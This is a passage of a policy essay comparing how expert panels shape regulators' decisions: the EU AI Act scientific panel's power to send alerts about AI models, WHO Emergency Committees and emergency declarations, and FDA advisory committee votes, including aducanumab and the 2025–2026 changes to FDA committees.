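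The first explanation fits the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic better, because the panel had an easier way to get the same result. An alert would mostly have set a deadline for a decision that the Commission had already taken. But this is little evidence of whether the panel could use its power when it had to. The members' influence in October and November depended on the AI Office wanting their help. The Office had opened the inquiry before they contributed their questions, and it could have left out any question it disliked. If it had, no deadline would have applied and the public would not have known.

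The power would be most useful for a model that the AI Office had overlooked, or preferred to leave alone for political reasons. The members would then have no existing inquiry to add their questions to, so they would have to write an alert themselves and find a majority for it.

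## How WHO declares an emergency on expert advice

The EU panel has sent no known alert, so nobody can yet judge how officials respond to its formal warnings. There is more evidence from WHO, whose Directors-General have declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) nine times since 2009. A committee of outside experts met before eight of those declarations, and in one of the eight cases most members reportedly opposed declaring an emergency.

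### What counts as an emergency

The International Health Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries and may require a coordinated response. They set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, so a few cases of one disease can qualify when thousands of cases of another do not.

In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied this definition to an outbreak of the rare Bundibugyo strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, but doctors there suspected 246, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. He took this to mean the outbreak could be much larger. For this reason, and because there was no approved vaccine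 or treatment, he concluded that the event was extraordinary. Other states were also at risk, since two people who had travelled from the DRC had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, and one had died. He argued that countries would have to work together to find out how far the virus had spread and to control it.

### From an outbreak to a declaration

Under Article 12 of the Regulations, the Director-General can declare an emergency but must first consult the state where the outbreak is happening. If that state agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must also ask the committee whether the event is an emergency. The affected government can therefore briefly delay a declaration but cannot veto it.

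Until 2026, Directors-General always put both questions to the committee before declaring an emergency. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the first case, in which the committee met on 25 April 2009 and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency the same day.

Under Article 48, at least one committee member should be a nominee of the affected state. Article 49 covers the meeting, which is closed to the public. The Director-General sets the agenda and supplies the information. The affected state has a right to present its views but may not ask for a postponement to prepare them. The committee then sends its own views to the Director-General.

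Committee meetings are typically short. The February 2025 meeting on mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, was a five-hour video call attended by 14 of the 16 members (*Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025). A WHO lawyer explained the members' role, an ethics officer explained the rules on declaring interests, and officials from countries including the DRC, Uganda and the United Kingdom presented their views.

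The committee's advice is one of five things that Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider. The others are the information from the affected state, the scientific evidence, an assessment of the risks (to health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic), and four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations. *Global Public Health Security* lists these questions: whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel and trade. States use the same questions to decide whether they must report an outbreak to WHO, and they must do so if the answer to any two is yes. Article 12 does not rank the five considerations, so a Director-General can lawfully decide that the other four outweigh the committee's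 advice.

### The new pandemic emergency

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The text reproduced by the Council of the EU defines it as a PHEIC that arises from a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely to and within multiple states, be overwhelming their health systems and be causing substantial social or economic disruption, or pose a high risk of all three. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic begins.

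The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states party to the Regulations, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). The earlier version continued to apply to the other 14. The Director-General decides whether an event reaches the higher level, a pandemic emergency, after considering the same matters as for an ordinary PHEIC. No Director-General has declared one so far. Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not qualify, and the committee agreed.

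The new level adds few legal duties, so its main use is probably to get the attention of governments that have grown used to PHEICs.

### How often Directors-General have followed the advice

The table covers every declaration up to early December 2026. There were none in 2025.

| Declared | Event | Committee's advice beforehand | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | In favour | August 2010 |
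| 5 May 2014 | International spread of polio | In favour | Continuing |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | In favour | March 2016 |
| 1 February 2016 | Birth defects and nerve disorders with a suspected link to Zika virus | In favour | November 2016 |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in the DRC | In favour, after advising against it three times | June 2020 |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | In favour, after failing to agree a week earlier | May 2023 |
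| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | No consensus; reportedly nine against and six for | May 2023 |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, new variant in Africa | In favour | September 2025 |
| 17 May 2026 | Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in the DRC and Uganda | None; the committee agreed two days later | Continuing |

Seven of the nine declarations followed advice in favour, and no Director-General is known to have rejected a committee's recommendation to declare an emergency. Directors-General have also nearly always accepted advice against a declaration, which committees gave 13 times before October 2018, mostly about the respiratory disease MERS. Chan, who declared the first four emergencies, continued to follow her committees even after critics accused some of WHO's influenza advisers of having ties to drug companies.

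This high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of the committees' influence than it looks, because the Director-General chooses the members, the questions and the date, and WHO's staff provide much of the evidence the committees consider. A Director-General who wants a declaration can wait until the case for it is strong. One who doesn't want the question raised can decline to convene a committee, as happened with the cholera outbreak that began in Haiti in 2010. The Director-General and the committee would probably agree most of the time even if the Director-General gave the committee's opinion no weight.

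In 2026, Tedros declared an emergency before convening the committee, which shows how much the committee's role depends on the Director-General's choices. He told a WHO media briefing (2026) that no Director-General had done this before, and that he did it because urgent action was needed. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries, as Article 12 requires. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* (2026) reported that the committee, led by the South African physician Lucille Blumberg, met two days after the declaration and agreed with him.

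The legal basis for this order is sound but slightly awkward. Under Article 12, the question of whether there is an emergency goes to the committee only when the Director-General and the affected state disagree. But the same article includes the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider, and Tedros had none when he made his decision. His statement of 17 May mentions the other evidence he weighed but not the committee's advice.

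Tedros gained at least two days, which matter in an Ebola outbreak. But the committee members could no longer give their opinion freely, because disagreeing would have meant contradicting a public declaration that health workers were already acting on. Their agreement is therefore weaker independent evidence than it would have been on 16 May. They had more time before their second meeting on 18 August, when they advised that the emergency was continuing and Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

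### Ebola in the DRC, 2018–2019

The earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC began in August 2018 in North Kivu, a province with armed conflict and a highly mobile population. The committee met in October and advised that "a PHEIC should not be declared at this time". When it met again in April 2019, it found "no added benefit" in a declaration. The Regulations do not mention added benefit, and earlier committees that advised against a declaration had said that the conditions were not met.

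In June the virus reached Uganda, where a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died. The committee met again on 14 June, when more than 1,300 people had died, and for the third time advised against declaring an emergency. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that there was "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and "potentially a lot to lose", according to SciDev.Net's *WHO Under Pressure Over Ebola Response* (2019). The members particularly feared harm to the Congolese economy. WHO officially gave a different reason, that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria for a PHEIC. Tedros accepted the advice.

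Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical charity Wellcome, told SciDev.Net that he respected the decision but thought a declaration "would have been justified", because it would have brought political support and money that the response lacked.

The official reason is hard to defend, because the virus had already crossed a border and a ten-month outbreak in a conflict zone surely had the potential to require a coordinated international response. Aavitsland's reason was much better. Panicked border closures by neighbouring countries could have cut off supplies and health workers and pushed travellers onto unmonitored paths.

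But under the Regulations, the committee's job is to advise on whether an emergency exists. WHO can address worries about overreaction separately, in its recommendations, by advising countries to keep their borders open. If members let politics affect their factual judgment, outsiders cannot tell whether "no" means that the outbreak is under control or that declaring an emergency would do harm. The Director-General, who answers to the member states, is also better placed than a group of epidemiologists to weigh the diplomatic consequences.

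A case then appeared in Goma, a Congolese city on the Rwandan border with an international airport. The committee met on 17 July and recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. More than 1,600 people had died by then, and outside experts had been saying for some time that the outbreak met the conditions, according to AP's *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency* (2019). WHO advised against any restrictions on travel or trade, but it had already advised against travel and border restrictions in June, without declaring an emergency.

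The EU panel's members could face the same temptation. They have no duty to send an alert, so they can decide not to send one about a model they consider dangerous if they think it would not help.

### COVID-19, January 2020

WHO's committee on the new coronavirus had 15 members, including the Korean virologist Youngmee Jee, who described its work in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). At the first meeting, on 22 January, the members split almost evenly. Tedros asked them to continue the next day, but they still could not agree. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were few cases outside China and the committee lacked important data. Some also disliked having to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing. The committee did not recommend a declaration and said it should meet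 again within about ten days. Tedros again accepted its advice.

He reconvened the members on 30 January, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries and the virus had begun to spread between people outside China. This time they recommended a declaration, and he made it the same day.

An independent review for WHO's member states later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. If so, the split delayed the declaration by eight days. The delay probably did not matter much, since many governments did little in the month after the declaration. They took their strictest measures around the time in March when Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no meaning in the Regulations at the time. This does not excuse the delay, because some countries might have used the extra week well. Jee wrote that one purpose of a declaration was to prompt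 countries with weak public health systems to prepare, and these countries would have had the most to gain from an early warning.

The 2024 amendments addressed only part of this problem. Negotiators had discussed an intermediate alert below a PHEIC, which would have suited the members who had doubts on 22 January, but the member states instead added a level above a PHEIC, so a committee that is unsure about an outbreak in its first weeks still has to answer yes or no.

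### Mpox, July 2022

In the spring of 2022 mpox began to spread in countries where it had been rare, mainly among men who have sex with men. The committee first met on 23 June, when there were over 2,100 cases in 42 countries, and advised against a declaration. When it met again on 21 July, there were about 17,000 cases in some 75 countries. The members could not agree, with nine reportedly against a declaration and six in favour.

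The members who favoured a declaration argued that the outbreak plainly met the legal definition and that more waves were likely. Those who opposed it pointed out that few patients became severely ill (only five people outside Africa had died). They added that the disease had hardly spread beyond one group, whose members might suffer more stigma if WHO declared a global emergency.

Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. He said that the virus was spreading quickly in new ways that scientists did not understand well enough, and that he believed the outbreak met the criteria. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support.

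He was clearly entitled to do this, and I do not read it as contempt for the experts. Six of the 15 agreed with him, so he was choosing between two views that well-informed people held. The opponents' point about stigma also concerned the effects of an announcement more than the nature of the outbreak, so he could accept everything they said about the disease and still disagree with their conclusion. Cases in Europe and the Americas fell in the following months, and he ended the emergency in May 2023. The case numbers alone do not show whether the declaration contributed to the fall or had never been needed.

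Under the EU panel's rules, a vote of nine to six against would have stopped any alert from going to the AI Office.

### Whether committees apply the criteria consistently

Critics have complained for years that the committees apply the definition unevenly. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026), a paper on the rival alarm system of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, notes frequent criticism of the committees' membership, deliberations and use of the criteria. The clearest example of uneven application is the changing language of the Ebola statements in 2018 and 2019. Another is the treatment of missing data. In January 2020 several committee members thought it made declaring an emergency over COVID-19 premature, but in May 2026 Tedros gave it as a reason to declare one over Ebola.

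Some critics object to the criteria for declaring an emergency. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, which draws lessons from the West African Ebola epidemic, argues that WHO gave too much weight to current case numbers and too little to whether a country needed outside help. The paper proposes making that need a primary condition, since an outbreak is most likely to grow where hospitals and laboratories cannot cope. This change would have favoured an earlier declaration in 2014, but it might also produce many more declarations, because poor countries need outside help with many outbreaks that never spread far.

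The Annex 2 questions are also open to interpretation. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, examined how well the questions work when states use them to decide what to report. They concluded that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who apply them could improve the results. They studied governments, not Emergency Committees, but a Director-General has to consider the same questions, which use imprecise terms such as "serious" and "unusual".

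It is hard to prove inconsistency from so few cases. MERS reached more than 24 countries without a declaration, while H1N1 influenza had appeared in only three when Chan declared an emergency. But MERS mostly spread inside hospitals and influenza spreads easily almost anywhere, so the difference was not necessarily arbitrary. Political explanations are also hard to prove. Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg, who compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika, suggested that the world reacted faster when Americans were among the infected. However, a disease that has reached the United States has usually spread widely, which is a good medical reason for alarm.

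WHO and its advisers have defended some of these decisions. In June 2019 Aavitsland argued, in effect, that experts should consider whether a declaration would help. Tedros said that year that declaring an emergency would be the wrong way to raise money, which answers part of Farrar's case but not his point about political support. In 2022 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* criticised the response to COVID-19. WHO replied that the commission's report contained "several key omissions and misinterpretations", including about the declaration and the speed of WHO's actions.

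The member states seem to have thought the method needed work. In the resolution that adopted the 2024 amendments, they asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions and to review it regularly with them. A published method would at least make it easier to see when a committee departed from it.

### What a declaration obliges states to do

A declaration obliges states to do little. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* lists its main practical results as information for all states, a meeting of the Emergency Committee, and temporary recommendations. These recommendations are non-binding under the Regulations and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

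WHO's recommendations can be very detailed. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists the recommendations for the Bundibugyo outbreak. WHO asked the DRC and Uganda to monitor every contact of a patient for 21 days and to screen travellers at all exit points. It asked their neighbours to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours. It did not recommend that any country suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected countries. WHO also asked all states to report every three months on what they had done, but it cannot punish a government that ignores the request.

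The binding duties in the Regulations apply whether or not there is an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, states must report serious outbreaks, appoint an office to communicate with WHO, and maintain the capacity to detect and respond to disease. A state may also impose stricter measures than WHO recommends. If those measures interfere significantly with travel or trade, the state must give WHO its scientific reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. Many countries restricted travel from China in early 2020 although WHO had advised against it, and none of them faced a penalty.

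A declaration also releases little money from WHO itself. By the committee's first meeting on the 2026 outbreak, Tedros had approved $3.9 million in emergency funds, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* (2026). A large response depends on what donors and national governments decide to give, so a declaration works mainly by persuading them, and it has to be public to do that. An EU alert, by contrast, could stay confidential and still lead to a binding demand, because the Commission has legal powers over AI companies that WHO has never had over states.

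## How the FDA uses the votes of its advisory committees

WHO's nine declarations are a small sample for judging how authorities treat expert advice. The FDA's advisory committees have voted hundreds of times, mostly on whether the evidence for a new medicine is good enough. Researchers who compared these votes with the agency's later decisions found that the two matched in about four out of five cases, or slightly more. As with WHO's committees, this high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the experts influenced the decisions.

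### From the agency's question to its decision

The director of the division reviewing a product usually decides whether to consult a committee, according to the FDA's website. The law seldom requires it. The FDA's draft guidance for staff (2008) recommends a meeting when public interest is very high, when the matter is controversial or when the agency needs expertise it lacks. Otherwise, it advises staff to generally do without one, because meetings take a lot of time and money. If a drug contains an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved, the law requires the agency either to consult a committee before approving the drug or to summarise its reasons for not consulting one.

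The FDA announces each committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. A committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair, most of whom are doctors, statisticians or other scientists. Most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. The agency can invite temporary members, such as patients or specialists in the disease, so the voters may differ from one drug to the next.

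Committee members receive briefing papers before the meeting, where the company presents its case, agency staff give their own analysis of the data, and members of the public, often patients, speak at an open hearing. The committee then holds a discussion. If there is a vote, all members vote at the same time. Someone then reads each member's name and vote aloud, and members may explain their votes.

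In its voting guidance, the FDA (2008) recommends questions that are not leading and have few qualifiers. It also tells chairs to check with the officials present before calling a vote on a question the agency has not posed. This is sensible because the FDA has screened the members' financial ties only for the announced topic, but it means that a committee cannot easily vote on something the agency would rather not ask.

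The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the head of the FDA, the Commissioner, "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee considers.

A vote can also be hard to interpret, because the question is often narrower than whether to approve the product. McKenzie, in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, described an April 2026 meeting on camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca. In the company's trial, patients changed treatment as soon as a test found a certain mutation, whereas doctors normally wait until the cancer has progressed. The FDA asked whether the drug showed a clinically meaningful benefit when used this way, and the committee voted 6–3 against. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, thought the members had become "really fixated" on whether patients lived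 longer, although AstraZeneca had not designed the trial to settle that. A "no" could therefore have meant that the drug did too little or that the member wanted a different trial.

### How often the FDA follows a vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares the FDA's actions with one committee vote from each of 376 meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products, held from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 83 cases (22%). In three quarters of these it was stricter than its advisers, usually declining to approve a product they had favoured. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, almost half of these stricter decisions fell in 2008 and 2009, so the agency may have been unusually cautious in those years.

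*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, the committee voted on approving a new drug. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had approved 97% of the drugs that received a positive vote and 33% of those that received a negative one.

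The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. The table compares their results for new products only, leaving out votes on new uses and on safety measures.

| Study and date of check | Votes | Agreement | FDA stricter | FDA more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, after one year | 271 | 79% | 48 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, after one year | 215 | 86% | 22 | 8 |
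| Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 | 207 | 88% | 5 | 20 |

After one year, both studies show that the FDA was stricter than its committees. The pattern reverses only when Daval and colleagues follow the drugs for longer, because a company whose drug is not approved the first time can run another trial and apply again. Among the drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Zhang's group would probably have seen a similar shift with a longer follow-up, since *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reported that 29 of the group's 48 refused products later won approval.

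This matters when interpreting the figures of 97% and 67%, which KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* cited in 2025. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs that a committee had opposed (12%), although the figures alone suggest that it overrules a third of its committees' objections. At least 12 of the 20 approvals in the last row came more than a year after the vote, and new evidence may have justified many of them.

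The FDA rarely asked the committees about the new evidence, though. Only eight drugs went back for a second vote. For six of them, the committee switched from opposing approval to supporting it, and the FDA approved all eight. It approved the 20 drugs in the table with no record of the committees changing their minds.

Votes on safety measures are the closest equivalent to an alert about an AI model, because they concern products already on sale. A committee might recommend a stronger warning, for example, or a drug's withdrawal. Brennan reported that in 12 of the 27 safety meetings in Zhang's sample, the FDA did not take the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three such cases among 26 votes, but they allowed more time. The samples differ too much for a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that the FDA usually acts on safety advice eventually but often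 acts late, which can leave a dangerous product unchanged for a long time.

### Why agreement does not measure influence

As at WHO, some agreement would occur even if officials ignored the advice, and for the FDA one can estimate how much. By November 2022 the committees in Daval's sample had favoured 71% of the new drugs and the agency had approved 78%. If the two had decided independently, they would have agreed in

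0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22 ≈ 0.62,

or 62% of cases. The actual figure was 88%, so votes and decisions are clearly connected, but this doesn't mean that one causes the other.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the committee and the FDA's reviewers agree because they read the same trials. The committee also hears the reviewers' analysis before it votes. Daval and colleagues accept that advisers may be predicting what the agency was already going to do. They also raise the possibility that the FDA organises meetings in a way that favours the decision it wants.

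The choice of cases can raise or lower the agreement rate. The FDA tends to convene committees for difficult products, which probably cause more disagreement than ordinary ones. But it can also avoid consulting a committee when it expects an unwelcome answer. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. The agency authorised that dose a few months later without reconvening the committee, which avoided a possible second vote against it.

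The wording of the question matters too. In 2019 the cancer committee considered selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of another trial, and the members voted eight to five to wait. The agency approved the drug before the results arrived. Researchers correctly count this as a disagreement, but some of the eight might have voted for approval if the agency had asked only whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that reducing a meeting to one yes-or-no vote also hides any hesitation that members expressed.

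Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee's vote when the committee was divided. Officials may find a near-unanimous vote hard to ignore, but it is equally possible that the evidence in those cases was clear enough to persuade both the committee and the officials.

A better test would record what the agency's reviewers wanted before the meeting and see how often a contrary vote changed the outcome. That would be difficult because the reviewers often disagree with each other. Reshma Ramachandran, a doctor and health researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that the FDA often uses committees to help settle internal disagreements. A committee that settled one might have great influence, but the final decision would look like any other case in which the FDA and its committee agreed.

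### Aducanumab

The best-known case in which the FDA went against its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain that many scientists believe contribute to the disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later announced that one of them, EMERGE (Study 302), was positive when further data were included. The other, ENGAGE (Study 301), still showed no benefit.

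The FDA put the evidence on aducanumab to its committee on nervous system drugs on 6 November 2020. The agency's experts disagreed about it. According to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, the FDA statistician Tristan Massie saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed Alzheimer's disease and wanted another trial. The committee's members criticised the agency for presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

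Eleven members voted on four questions, and FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) let them answer "uncertain" as well as yes or no. The first question was whether EMERGE, viewed "without regard for" the failed trial, provided strong evidence of effectiveness. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen’s Alzheimer’s Treatment*. The second question concerned a smaller early trial. The third was whether the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease, and five voted yes, none voted no and six were uncertain. The last was whether, given all the evidence, it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary proof that the drug worked. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported that ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

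The FDA never asked the members whether it should approve the drug, although news reports often describe this last result as a vote of ten out of eleven against approval. Still, the members' answers gave the agency little basis for an ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval. This allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that officials consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the surrogate was the reduction in plaques. Biogen had to confirm the benefit in another trial within nine years, according to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers.

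Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended the decision by saying that aducanumab "favorably modifies a key pathological process" (Medical Xpress, 2021). In its published explanation, the FDA added that the drug had substantially reduced plaques in every trial, and that the agency had kept deliberating after the committee gave its views. Billy Dunn, the head of the agency's neuroscience office, thanked the committee's chair for its "candid discussion and feedback" in a memo on the day of the approval (Dunn, 2021, in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*).

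Three of the committee's members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Cavazzoni replied that the agency strongly disagreed, according to an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Kesselheim also worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, so it is not entirely the work of outsiders, but its data come from public minutes that anyone can check.

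The FDA was legally entitled to use accelerated approval, and its argument about plaques was not absurd, but its treatment of the committee is much harder to defend. The agency admits that the members never discussed accelerated approval, and Alzforum reported that officials had explicitly told them it was not under consideration. The approval then depended on whether removing plaques is likely to help patients. A panel of neurologists could have answered that question, and the agency had seven months between the meeting and the approval to ask them. The members might well have objected that the drug had also removed plaques in ENGAGE, where patients did not benefit.

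The case also shows that counting how often the FDA agrees with its committees can miss a committee's influence. Aducanumab appears in the statistics as a vote that the FDA rejected, but the committee may have influenced the outcome. If its members had accepted EMERGE as proof, the agency could have granted an ordinary approval without relying on a surrogate, and perhaps without requiring a further trial. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so the trial never showed whether the agency's prediction was right.

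Approvals against a committee's advice remained rare. A study by the consultancy 3D Communications found six such approvals from 2017 to 2022, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA has increasingly avoided such conflicts by not asking for a vote. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 but only 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Daval and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with only 6% in 2021. The FDA approved the other 94% without a vote, so a policy of following every vote would not have affected them.

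It is unclear why the number of meetings fell. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective about holding them because they are expensive, or may rely more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. The pandemic probably disrupted some meetings, but the agency could hold them by video, and the decline had begun years earlier.

Some critics of product meetings still want the FDA to get at least as much outside advice. Robert Califf, Commissioner under President Biden, wanted committees to spend more time on scientific problems that affect many products, according to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future*. He also once suggested that committees might do better to discuss a product without voting. The FDA would still have received their advice, but journalists and companies would have had no vote count to use in judging its decision.

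### Invited panels in 2025

The number of meetings fell further after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At first the cause seemed temporary. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Freeze Raises Concerns Of Delayed, More Controversial Approvals* reported that limits on public communications at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, were preventing the FDA from announcing meetings. But by September the FDA had held seven meetings, down from 22 in the same period a year earlier.

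One of the seven was about Rexulti, an antipsychotic that its makers wanted to sell for post-traumatic stress disorder. In July the committee voted 10–1 that the makers had not established its effectiveness, and the FDA rejected the application in September. The FDA then held no committee meeting on a drug application until the end of April 2026.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News, he thought the meetings were a great deal of work for companies and officials, and were useful mainly for showing the public how the FDA reasoned. He believed the agency could also do this by publishing its rejection letters promptly, as it had just begun to do. He preferred to ask committees broader questions, such as how to measure whether drugs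 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, are working.

Tidmarsh had a point about the broader questions, since one good answer can improve many trials. But a rejection letter is a poor substitute for a meeting. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, noted that the agency sends the letter after it has made a decision that a committee could still have changed. The letters also cover only rejections, and the aducanumab dispute was about an approval. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has considered.

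Within days Tidmarsh denied saying that the FDA would abandon the committees, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. A department spokesperson said the agency would decide case by case whether to convene a committee. That had always been the rule, so the statement did not commit the agency to anything.

Meanwhile, the Commissioner, Marty Makary, had begun to hold what the agency called "expert panels" of scientists he had invited. KFF Health News reported that many of them shared his views on the panels' topics, which included antidepressants and hormone replacement therapy for menopause symptoms. Makary wanted to remove the FDA's strongest warning from the hormone products. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, attended the July 2025 panel on these products and said the agency had called it hastily and given the public no chance to read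 the materials or comment on them.

A Commissioner may consult anyone he likes, but if he picks advisers because he knows their opinions, an outsider can learn almost nothing about the evidence from their support, even if they are right. If the FDA followed such panels every time, the agreement rate would not show deference. Makary had himself argued for the formal process. In early 2022, he called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee.

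### The committees' return in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the cancer committee ended the nine-month gap with votes on two AstraZeneca drugs. It opposed camizestrant and voted 7–1 for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer. Makary left the FDA soon afterwards, as did Vinay Prasad, who had run its centre for vaccines and gene therapies. According to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, their temporary successors, Kyle Diamantas and Karim Mikhail, have said publicly that they want more committee meetings.

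The new leaders could bring the meetings back without changing any law, so their successors could stop them again just as easily. The EU panel is better protected because it has the right to act on its own initiative.

Not all of the revived committees have appeared to give careful advice. In July one panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for their supposed health benefits. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported little substantial evidence that the peptides were safe or effective, and described the vote as a victory for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. FDA staff had worried beforehand about conflicts of interest on the panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

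Later that month the committee on gene and cell therapies met to consider treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma that the agency had previously rejected. Shortly before the meetings, the committee had only four standing members. The FDA could fill the other seats with temporary members and did not have to name them until two days before. Nicholas Richardson, a former FDA deputy director, told BioSpace that continuity matters because members learn from one meeting to the next. The agency also has more say over who votes on a particular product when most of the committee's members are temporary.

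On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new committee members. It promised to first consider nominations for voting seats that arrived by 30 November, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). Filling the vacancies would make the committees less dependent on temporary members.

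## When a regulator must answer its experts

WHO, the FDA and the AI Office may all reject what their experts tell them, but they have different duties to explain why. The AI Office's duty is the weakest, at least when it rejects a qualified alert.

Oddly, the AI Office must explain itself to the panel when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert about a danger to the whole Union, which is a more serious matter. Suppose a rapporteur wants confidential documents from an AI company, and a third of the panel (20 members) supports the request. If the AI Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, Article 16(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires it to give the panel its reasons. It must also give reasons to national market surveillance authorities when it refuses them the panel's help. But Article 19, which deals with alerts,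 provides only that the AI Office "shall close" an alert if it decides against any measures, even when 31 members have backed the alert.

The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, also learns less about alerts than about the panel's requests for documents. The AI Office must regularly report those requests and their outcomes to the Board. After an alert, it has to inform the Board only if it is about to launch a measure, so the member states might never hear of an alert that it closed. If the AI Office does launch a measure, the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on it. Panel members would presumably learn that an alert had been closed only from the change in the electronic interface, with no further explanation.

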